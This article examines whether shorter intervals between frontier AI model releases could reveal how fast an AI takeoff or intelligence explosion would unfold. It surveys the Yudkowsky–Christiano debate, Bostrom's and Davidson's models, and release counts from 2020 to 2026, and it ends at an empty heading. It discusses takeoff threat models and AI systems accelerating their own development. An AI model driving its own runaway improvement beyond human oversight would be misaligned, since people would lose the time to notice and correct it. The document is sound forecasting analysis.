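# Intervals between frontier AI model releases as a test of takeoff speed

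## The takeoff debate and the proposal to test it with release dates

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who study the question have long disagreed about whether that period would last days, months or many years. The answer matters because people would have time to notice trouble and respond during a takeoff of several years, but almost none during one of several days. In 2026 several commentators proposed looking for early evidence in the public release dates of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the best performance available when they come out. They reasoned that if AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, companies should finish frontier models sooner, and the release interval, the number of days between one release and the next, should shrink.

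### From the intelligence explosion to fast takeoff

Most later writers start from an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Most of the later dispute is about a separate question, whether each round of redesign would take an hour or a decade.

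In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to turn Good's argument into a question about rates of return, asking how much extra ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads. A reaction with k at 0.999 dies away after about a thousand neutrons for each one that began it, while a reaction with k at 1.001 grows until something stops it. Fermi's pile ran at 1.0006. Because a small share of the neutrons arrived late, its output doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough for his team to control. Had the prompt neutrons alone reached 1.0006, the output would have doubled every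 tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky then described three worlds for AI. In the "fizzle", k is below one. An AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gets back only log(w), and reinvesting that return adds almost nothing. If w is 1,000, the first return is about 6.908 and the second about 6.915. In the "combustion", k is slightly above one, as it arguably has been for the world economy for many decades, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy until output takes between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky attributed this view, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in a book by both men. In the "explosion", k is well above one. A single system rewrites its own software, acquires more hardware, and gets far ahead of everyone else before anyone has time to build a new chip factory. People call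 this last case "hard takeoff", or "foom".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on the categories in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his treatment of the subject, sets them out, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also offered a simple equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

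Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI itself supplies much of the effort, optimization power rises with the system's intelligence. Whether progress then speeds up depends on whether recalcitrance rises faster, which is Yudkowsky's question about returns in different terms.

### Christiano's case for slow takeoff

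Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output completes a doubling over four years before it first completes a doubling in one year. AI Impacts, a research group, lists this definition alongside Bostrom's.

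Christiano's term "slow takeoff" is misleading, because it describes what would be the fastest economic change in history. He took the current growth rate to be 3 to 4 per cent a year, at which the world economy doubles in about twenty years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Bostrom would have called such a takeoff "moderate". "Slow" has since come to mean a takeoff that spreads over years, with weaker AI systems transforming the economy first, and "fast" one that lasts days to months, often with little visible warning.

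Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would already be worth a great deal of money and confer great military power, so somebody will have paid for it and put it to use. Likewise, he argues, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will precede one that is great at it, so the world will have been changing quickly for some time before the great one arrives.

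Much of the dispute is about the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains differ modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build reactors, so a small change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in results. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should increase more steadily.

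Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's premise about precursors but rejected his conclusion. In their written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) repeatedly debated whether a system with 95 per cent of the technology has close to 95 per cent of the effect. Yudkowsky thought that historically it mostly had not. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Mediocre self-improvement might precede great self-improvement by a month or an hour, he argued, just as a nuclear pile with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 comes shortly before one at 1.001. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from doing much to the economy, so that growth would stay near its trend until the world ended abruptly. In that case, Christiano's economic criterion would give no warning.

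### Duration, continuity and starting point

Arguments about takeoff often conflate three separate questions: how long it lasts, whether it comes as a jump, and when it starts.

AI progress can be continuous and still be over quickly. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano imagined AI progress with doubling times of twelve months, then six, then three. Each step follows gradually from the one before, but the sum 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never exceeds 24 months, so the whole process would be over in two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes the same complaint about the vocabulary, and contrasts gradual acceleration with a world in which one key insight carries AI from far below human level to human level or beyond. Such a jump could also follow a long quiet period, and an outside observer would see only the quiet until the jump happened.

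The measured length of a takeoff depends on how its starting point is defined. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* puts the start at a threshold that people often describe as human-level. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, measures from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate 100 per cent. Others would start when AI first meaningfully speeds up its own development. By that standard, takeoff had already started by February 2026, when the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 12* announced that the intelligence explosion had begun. Two people could agree on every event between now and superintelligence and still disagree about whether the takeoff was fast, because one started counting three years earlier.

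### The search for a bet

The two camps disagree mainly about what happens before superintelligence, so they ought to be able to find something to bet on. In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds* in an online chat, and Christiano then joined him to look for predictions they disagreed on.

Early in the debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky got stuck on measurement. Christiano asked whether one could at least measure how fast researchers improve their AI systems. Yudkowsky replied, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He felt that something had gone faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020 but could not say what. Christiano suggested measuring the fall in the computing power needed for a given task, or the change in output quality at fixed spending. Yudkowsky thought the first would be nice to know but saw no obvious link between it and anything important.

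They next considered Codex, OpenAI's then-new coding assistant, as a test. Christiano expected its value to grow along a smooth curve. Yudkowsky suggested that he might win if its income looked "jumpier", and immediately asked how they would quantify that. World economic growth of 10 per cent in a single year seemed more promising, because Yudkowsky agreed that growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. But no comparable observation would have counted in Yudkowsky's favour. "You don't get to win until doom," Christiano told him, and he complained that nothing observed before then seemed able to contradict the fast-takeoff view.

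Christiano and Yudkowsky did eventually find one bet, which Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records. It was on whether an AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Christiano said that a gold might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. He also warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because so few people had been working on theorem proving. He wrote that they had failed to find a disagreement on questions that bore more directly on the theory.

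Yudkowsky won. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and according to a comment below his post, Christiano confirmed the result. But this was weak evidence. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. Yudkowsky and Christiano had been eager to disagree in public, but after months of searching, this question about school mathematics was the only one they had found.

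### The proposal

Release dates are an appealing indicator of takeoff speed because they are public and easy to collect. The economist Tyler Cowen sketched how they might be used in *Recursive self-improvement from AI models*, published on Marginal Revolution in February 2026. Gaps of six months or a year between releases had been common, but OpenAI released a version of its Codex model on 18 December 2025 and a much more powerful one less than two months later. At that pace, four major updates a year seemed easy to Cowen, and if each model helped to build the next, the wait might fall to a month by the third update. He thought improvement might soon be five to ten times faster, with AI doing most of the programming.

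Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about the use of AI, stated the idea in its most testable form on 19 June 2026. Mollick (2026) wrote that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, companies should release both models and the products around them at a rising rate. He added that this appeared to be happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at any other lab, including those that had seemed to be catching up the year before.

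This requires much less than Good's intelligence explosion. Engineers use the current model to write the software that trains and tests its successor, so the successor arrives sooner and helps more with the next one. A general name for this mechanism is the research feedback loop. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), an analysis that appeared the next day, stresses that a model does not change itself between versions. Instead, the company's staff use it to develop the next version. Anthropic's staff build the next Claude with Claude Code, and OpenAI's staff use Codex to work on Codex. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's history in similar terms, starting from when people simply wrote code and documents on laptops.

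Release dates have advantages as a measure of takeoff speed. They are public, and there are many of them. By mid-2026 SwiftAlerts counted 13 major releases from Anthropic and 11 from OpenAI since the start of 2023. Measuring the intervals between them doesn't require an agreed test of intelligence, which avoids Yudkowsky's problem with the Y-axis, at least for this one quantity. Mollick's version also compares labs. Cheaper computing or a growing market should speed up releases at every lab, whereas a feedback loop should speed them up at the labs that have one. His claim would fail if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped speeding up while their use of AI in research kept growing, or if all the other labs sped up just as much.

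SwiftAlerts made the comparison and found the pattern. Over the period it studied, Anthropic's annual rate of releases roughly tripled, to six, and OpenAI's more than doubled, to five. The rate at DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, held steady, Google's stayed flat until a burst in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta stopped releasing frontier models after April 2025. Mollick reports in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that the leading American labs are releasing better models faster than ever, but adds that "it isn't just release timing", citing tests of how much human work a model can do unaided.

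Release intervals mean little without a stated rule for which releases count. A release is the point at which a company makes a distinct model available to the public. A point release is an update to an existing generation, such as a move from version 5 to version 5.5. If a lab puts out version 5 on 1 January, version 5.5 on 1 March and version 6 on 1 June, it has intervals of 59 and 92 days if point releases count, and a single interval of 151 days if they do not. Usage of the term varies. SwiftAlerts, for example, says that it leaves out point releases, but it counts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as major versions.

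### The view that release frequency is mostly marketing

Critics can reply that release frequency by itself mostly reflects marketing. The company decides when an improved model gets a new version number, and whether to present six months of work in one large announcement or three smaller ones. A lab that wants attention, or wants to answer a rival, can release models more often without making faster research progress. SwiftAlerts concedes much of this, noting that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same steeper line. Cowen's own list of things that delay a release includes the legal department and the marketing plan.

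Christiano had made a similar point in 2021, well before anyone proposed the test. He expected the usefulness of coding models to rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". He believed in the feedback loop as firmly as anyone in the debate, but he still treated release timing as noise.

Other doubts concern the loop itself. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article on recursive self-improvement, quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, on "data and compute bottlenecks." It also quotes Mollick, who found "some marketing" alongside a lot of sincere belief in Anthropic's account of how AI was raising its productivity.

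In *The Release Clock*, Segreto extrapolates the trend in release dates to a new model every day by around 2029. Each model could add only a little at that pace, and Segreto guesses that capability would grow two- to threefold a year, far less than the release frequency alone might suggest. He prefers to track the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. On that measure, a lab that released small gains every week would look much the same as one that saved them up and released twice a year.

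## What takeoff theories predict for release intervals

Theories of takeoff are about how fast AI capability rises. Getting from one of them to a prediction about release dates requires an assumption about when a lab releases a model. The simplest is that the lab waits until capability has risen by a fixed step since its last release. If C is capability on some scale and D is the step, then

release interval ≈ D / (rate at which C rises)

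If a lab's best model improves by 0.05 points a day and the lab releases a model after every 6 points of improvement, it will release one every 120 days. If progress becomes twice as fast, the interval falls to 60 days. Cowen and Mollick both relied on something like this relation when they took more frequent releases as a sign of faster research.

### Three kinds of progress

Steady progress gives constant intervals, so a lab that starts with 120 days stays at 120 days.

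Now suppose the rate of progress grows by a fixed percentage each year. This doesn't require any help from AI. A lab whose budget, staff and supply of chips all grow by a fixed percentage might progress in this way. If the rate starts at v and grows continuously at rate g, the nth release comes at time

t(n) = (1/g) × ln(1 + n × gD/v)

Each interval is shorter than the one before, but by a smaller proportion each time. Far along the series, the nth interval is close to 1/(gn). Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, the releases never converge on a particular date.

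In a research feedback loop, the rate of progress depends on capability rather than on the date. If a lab releases a model at each step in capability, and each step makes research 25 per cent faster, every interval is 1/1.25, or 0.8, times as long as the last. If the first interval lasts 120 days, the infinite series adds up to 120 / (1 − 0.8) = 600 days, which, taken literally, means the lab releases infinitely many models before day 600.

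The table compares the three, with the exponential rate set to double about once a year (every 373 days).

| Interval | Steady progress | Rate grows exponentially with time | Rate grows 25% with each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 120 days | 120 days | 120 days |
| 2nd | 120 | 98 | 96 |
| 3rd | 120 | 83 | 77 |
| 4th | 120 | 72 | 61 |
| 5th | 120 | 63 | 49 |
| 10th | 120 | 40 | 16 |
| 20th | 120 | 23 | 2 |
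| Sum of all intervals | no limit | no limit | 600 days |

After five releases, the two accelerating labs look similar. Their fifth intervals differ by two weeks, about as long as a problem found in final testing might delay a launch. But the feedback loop would reach its mathematical limit 197 days later. The lab with the growing budget would still be releasing a model every few weeks then, and would release its hundredth nearly five years after it started.

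In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how many intervals an observer would need for the easier task of telling constant intervals from ones that shrink by a constant factor. They assume that improvements arrive at random and that the observer knows both the starting rate and how much each improvement would speed up the next. To keep the chance of error at 5 per cent, the observer needs about 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3) intervals, where ℓ is the natural logarithm of the speed-up factor per step. The approximation is most accurate for small speed-ups. For a speed-up of 25 per cent, ℓ is 0.223 and the observer needs about nine intervals. An observer who doesn't know the starting rate might need 1.6 times as many, or about fourteen, although Li and colleagues have not proved that figure.

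Nine intervals would use up most of the time available. In the series that adds up to 600 days, about 80 days would remain after the ninth interval and 26 after the fourteenth. If the observer doesn't know how strong the speed-up would be, no fixed number of intervals guarantees a low error rate, because a weak enough speed-up looks like none. Li and colleagues modelled the arrival of research ideas, but they note that real observers see events such as model releases instead. It would help the observer if releases came more regularly than ideas, as they may, but not that companies also choose their release dates.

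### Early arguments from shrinking intervals

People argued from shrinking intervals long before there were any frontier models to count. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the cost of computing, which he took to halve every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would itself halve, to two years. He wrote this as a pair of equations:

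dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and A is a constant set so that the halving time is four years when c is 1. More researchers make computing cheaper, which lets the same spending buy more artificial researchers. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equal of the whole human community, and c reaches infinity in less than five years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth it takes between 21 and 22.

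Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped applying, and he predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Li and colleagues recall an example that makes his caution look sensible. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the same general kind to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

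In 1996 Yudkowsky put the argument more starkly, writing that computer power doubles every two years and would double every two *subjective* years once the researchers were AIs running on the computers they were improving. The first doubling after human equivalence would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole series would be over in four years. Replying on the same mailing list, Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power doubles with every two years of subjective work. Economists have since tried to address the second objection with models of AI research that estimate how much progress a given amount of research produces as the easy discoveries run out.

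### When AI help makes progress faster

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy contains one of the most detailed of these models. He calls it compute-centric because it measures AI systems by the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In the model, AI gradually takes over the tasks of AI research and people spend their time on the rest, so the remaining human tasks limit how much the research speeds up. Davidson guessed that automating 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40 per cent by about 1.8.

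Under the fixed-step rule, those factors would cut a 120-day interval to 92 and 67 days, but each cut would happen only once. If AI does 20 per cent of the work both this year and next, the interval falls to 92 days and stays there. It keeps falling only if the automated share keeps rising, or if the extra progress makes further progress easier. In Davidson's simulations the share does rise, and automation shortens the takeoff, as he measures it, by a factor of about 2.5. His median estimate for its length was about three years. He also allowed for delays caused by chips and long training runs, since millions of artificial researchers may have to wait for the same experiment to finish.

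Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at what happens after AI has taken over all the research, with the stock of chips held fixed. They explain the dynamics with a toy model. A single AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, then, the same chips can run two AIs. What happens next depends on how many papers the second doubling takes:

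- If it takes three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. Later doublings come faster still, and the model reaches infinity after eight months.
- If it takes four papers, they finish in two months. When the number of papers doubles every time, each doubling of efficiency takes two months for as long as the process lasts.
- If it takes six papers, they need three months, and the next doubling, at eighteen papers, takes four AIs four and a half months. Progress fizzles out.

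The four-paper case is hard to detect from release dates. AI does all the research and the artificial workforce keeps doubling, but the pace stays constant because new ideas become harder to find exactly as fast as the workforce grows.

Eth and Davidson summarize the balance in a number r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If a lab releases a model at each doubling, the table's shrinkage factor of 0.8 corresponds to an r of about 1.5.

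Estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether the intervals would shorten or lengthen. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their best guess for AI software, after allowing for the fixed stock of chips, was between 0.5 and 2. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at 2 it would take about 70 per cent as long. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30 to 60 per cent.

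The same balance matters while people still do much of the work. Suppose each step in capability takes 25 per cent more research than the one before. A lab then has to increase its research effort by 25 per cent per step to keep its releases 120 days apart. It can do that by hiring people and buying chips, or by having AI do the extra work. The interval is 120 days either way, so the release dates can't be used to tell which it did. For the intervals to shrink by the factor of 0.8, effort would have to grow by 56 per cent per step. A flat release record is therefore compatible with heavy automation.

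This is one reason to prefer evidence from inside the labs. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI is accelerating AI research. They want labs to monitor this themselves, and expect far worse results from outsiders who try to infer the level of automation from indirect signals.

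### Larger steps on a fixed calendar

So far the lab has released a model after each fixed step in capability. It could instead release on a fixed schedule, however much progress it has made. Suppose the lab whose research becomes 25 per cent faster with each step releases a model every 120 days. Its first release is one step better than what came before, and the next three improve on their predecessors by 1.3, 1.8 and 3.1 steps. The fifth interval would contain all the remaining steps, which are infinitely many in this calculation. The release dates alone would not show this acceleration, because the first four intervals would all be 120 days.

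Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes two reasons a curve of capability against time can get steeper. Each round of the feedback loop can bring a larger gain, or each round can take less time. He calls the length of a round the generation time. The usual equations treat AI progress as continuous, so they don't separate the two effects. When Ord modelled progress as a series of separate rounds, he found that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 shrink too slowly for this, while 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 shrink fast enough. The gain per round matters much less. If generation times shrink too slowly, the curve never becomes vertical, even when each round multiplies capability by an enormous and growing factor. With generation times that shrink fast enough, small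 additions to capability are enough to make the curve vertical, as long as their total grows without limit.

A takeoff could be very dangerous even if release intervals never shrink. The vertical curve is a mathematical idealization, and capability can grow much faster than exponentially even when the generation time stays constant. Ord regards this kind of growth as the default. In a model by Li and colleagues, capability never reaches infinity if labs always need three months to put an improvement to work. But with the returns to research that they use for illustration, its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a system that had improved tenfold since the start would have improved a hundredfold 6.4 months later, and ten-thousandfold 6.4 months after that.

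A lab with better training methods also has to choose between shorter intervals and larger steps. In Eth and Davidson's example, a lab whose training becomes thirty times more efficient could use a factor of three to shorten a two-month training run and the remaining factor of ten to train a stronger model. If each later run took 0.9 times as long as the one before it, any number of runs would fit into 20 months, or into eight months at 0.75 times. But efficiency used to shorten runs can't also be used to increase capability, so capability accelerates less than it otherwise would. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get anywhere near zero. Once they stop falling, any further acceleration has to come from larger steps, which would not show up in release dates.

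Release intervals can also shrink while the generation time stays the same, because a lab can develop several models at once. Three teams that each take a year to build a model can together release one every four months. Adding a fourth team shortens the interval to three months, although no model helps to build its successor any sooner.

### The choice of capability scale

The fixed-step rule also assumes agreement on what counts as an equal step. Suppose models can complete tasks that take a person eight hours, that this length doubles every 120 days, and that a capability index rises by 10 points with each doubling. The index then rises linearly, and a lab that releases a model after every 10-point gain releases one every 120 days.

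A second lab makes the same progress but releases a model whenever it can handle tasks eight hours longer than before, at 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48 hours. Its intervals are 120, 70, 50, 39 and 32 days. Someone comparing the two release records would conclude that the second lab had started to accelerate, when the labs differ only in their choice of unit.

Neither unit is obviously correct. An extra ten points may matter more near the top of an index than near the bottom, and going from eight-hour to sixteen-hour tasks may be much easier or much harder than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what the capability variable in these models should represent, since researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence to measure. Many of the models therefore track the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given set of chips can do. Efficiency is easier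 to define, but its growth is what Ord calls an explosion of labour, and it may leave out gains in intelligence altogether. Yudkowsky's question about the Y-axis therefore applies to release dates too, because the number of days between releases measures the speed of progress only if the difference in capability between them is known.

### Why a shorter interval says little about takeoff speed

Shrinking intervals would not favour fast takeoff over slow, even with an agreed scale and a lab that follows the fixed-step rule. Doubling times shrink in Christiano's slow takeoff, so releases would come steadily faster, as they would in a faster takeoff with a visible run-up.

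A sudden takeoff might produce no advance sign in release intervals. If a lab releases a model every two months, a run-up of only a month, which Yudkowsky thought possible, could begin and end between two releases. The earlier intervals would reflect ordinary research and could be constant, shrinking or growing.

Gradual models can also predict release intervals that give an observer little evidence until late in the takeoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative 18-month takeoff, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and assumed that computing power doubles every six months and that, with the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the end as at the start. His equations put the quarter marks on his capability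 index at roughly 11, 15, 17 and 18 months, so a lab that released a model at each mark would have intervals of 11, 4, 2 and 1 months. When the second model came out, the observer would have only two intervals to compare, and the takeoff would end about three months later.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a shorter interval helps distinguish the views. Suppose an observer gives a 40 per cent chance to no effective feedback loop, 40 per cent to a slow takeoff and 20 per cent to a fast one. Release intervals then halve within a year. The observer thinks this had a 30 per cent chance of happening without a feedback loop, through larger budgets or a change in marketing, and a 60 per cent chance in a slow takeoff. For a fast takeoff the chance is 55 per cent, the average of 80 per cent if there is a visible run-up and 30 per cent if the takeoff is sudden, which the observer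 considers equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observation and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| View | Probability before | Chance that intervals halve | Probability if they halve | Probability if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effective feedback loop | 40% | 30% | 26% | 53% |
| Slow takeoff | 40% | 60% | 51% | 30% |
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 55% | 23% | 17% |

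The halved interval is decent evidence of some feedback loop, but almost no evidence of how fast the takeoff will be. Slow takeoff was twice as likely as fast takeoff before taking the halving into account, and is about 2.2 times as likely after.

The result depends heavily on how the observer expects a fast takeoff to begin. An observer who gives a fast takeoff a 20 per cent probability and then sees the interval halve would raise that to 31 per cent if sure that the takeoff would have a visible run-up, but lower it to 14 per cent if sure that it would be sudden, as Yudkowsky was inclined to think.

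## What the release dates show, 2020 to 2026

The published counts all show that labs release frontier models far more often than they did in 2020. For 2026, some show the intervals still shrinking quickly and others show them barely changing, depending on which models they include.

### The wait for GPT-5

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 and released GPT-4 33 months later, in March 2023. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which records changes to its service for developers, dates GPT-5 to 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Segreto gives 29 months for the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but that is the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

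Some people concluded from the wait for GPT-5, and from its modest improvements, that progress had stalled. Two weeks after the release, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that GPT-5 was marginally better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. He attributed the abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He argued that at some point after GPT-4, larger models and more text began to bring smaller gains (a rise in recalcitrance, in Bostrom's terms). Companies therefore turned to post-training, which refines an already trained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared this to souping up a car instead of building a better one, and he expected incremental improvements rather than more leaps.

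The release dates never gave much support to the view that progress had stalled before GPT-5, because the wait for GPT-5 was about four months shorter than the wait for GPT-4. OpenAI also released other models in the meantime, and its changelog lists o1 in December 2024, GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and o3 in April 2025. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and capability rose faster once such models arrived. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear speed-up at around that time, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the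 answers. The speed-up may have been smaller in other areas, but at least some kinds of progress were accelerating during the wait for GPT-5.

The next intervals were much shorter. GPT-5.1 reached developers 98 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 followed 28 days later. GPT-6 Astra, the first model of the next whole-number generation, came out on 3 September 2026, less than 13 months after GPT-5. Capability also kept rising in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of autonomous software engineering, at about 60 per cent in 2024 and close to 100 per cent in 2025. Whole-number GPT versions provided only two intervals in five years, so anyone who judged the pace of AI by them would have missed most of this progress.

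### Counts of releases since 2023

More recent counts include more labs and models. Segreto counted 67 releases of flagship text and reasoning models from seven labs between 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 came out, and 16 July 2026. He treated models that a lab launched on the same day as one release. There were eight releases in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025, and 23 in the first six and a half months of 2026. With all seven labs in one sequence, the average interval between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in 2026.

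Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) covers 223 releases from ten labs. Keenable, an AI research tool, generated the report automatically from an online list, the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, and the company does not vouch for the contents. The list has 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, and dividing the days in each year by those numbers confirms Keenable's average intervals of 17.4, 6.6 and 4.3 days. The same calculation for the 55 releases up to the end of July 2026 gives 3.9 days. Only eight releases date from before 2023. OpenAI accounts for 63 of the total, nearly as many as Segreto counted for all seven of his labs, so the list must include many models that he would not have called flagships.

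In September 2026 an animated chart of releases by OpenAI and Anthropic drew nearly a million views on X. According to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the chart showed the two companies together releasing a model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. The outlet's own count for 2026 gave a similar figure of 19 days, based on eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the 265 days to 22 September. Even this small count required some judgement, since Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list launches on nine dates in that period, or seven without the mid-sized Sonnet models.

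| Count | What it includes | Labs | Period and number of releases | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | Flagship text and reasoning models; same-day launches count once | 7 | March 2023 to July 2026; 67 | 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025, 8 in 2026 |
| Keenable | Public frontier language models on one online list | 10 | June 2018 to July 2026; 223 | 17.4 days in 2023, 6.6 in 2024, 4.3 in 2025, 3.9 in 2026 |
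| Chart described by 新智元 | "Major" models, with no stated rule | OpenAI and Anthropic | Late 2022 to September 2026; 42 | 73 days in 2023, 18 in 2026 |
| 新智元, American labs | Flagship models | OpenAI and Anthropic | January to September 2026; 14 | 19 days |
| 新智元, Chinese labs | Flagship models | 10 | January to September 2026; at least 28 | Just over 9 days |

The intervals in different rows aren't comparable, because Keenable's list has 21 releases in 2023 and Segreto's has eight. It makes more sense to compare how much each interval changed. Between 2023 and 2025, Segreto's average interval fell by almost two-thirds and Keenable's by three-quarters. In 2026, Segreto's fell by a further 43 per cent, but Keenable's fell by only about 11 per cent.

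None of these counts supports the more dramatic forecasts. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared the chart of OpenAI and Anthropic releases and predicted that models would arrive daily by early 2027. The interval between the two companies' releases fell from 73 days to 18 in three years, halving about every year and a half. At that rate, it would take about six more years to reach one day. Adding the ten Chinese labs shortens the starting interval to just over six days, but reaching one day at the same rate would still take about four years.

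### Anthropic and OpenAI

New competitors can shorten a pooled interval even when no lab has become faster, so the intervals within each lab are better evidence for a feedback loop. Segreto found that Anthropic's average interval fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Over the same period, his pooled interval shrank by a factor of 3.6, compared with 4 for Anthropic and about 3 for OpenAI. New entrants can't explain the two companies' speedup, which was roughly as large as that of the industry as a whole.

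These averages come from very few releases. At intervals of 116 days, a lab releases about three models a year. The averages also depend on where the calculation starts. Anthropic's release notes list six models in the first half of 2026, from Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February to Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June. The five intervals between them average 29 days, which matches Segreto's figure. Including the previous interval, the 73 days from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 to that of Opus 4.6, raises the average to 36 days. Anthropic still sped up, but by less than the yearly halving that Segreto describes.

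Segreto also extended each lab's own trend. He projected that Anthropic would release a model every day by about 2031 and OpenAI by about 2033. For Google, a projection from its fastest year gave daily releases by 2029, but its average interval grew in 2026, and on that trend it would never reach daily releases.

### Mollick's comparison between labs

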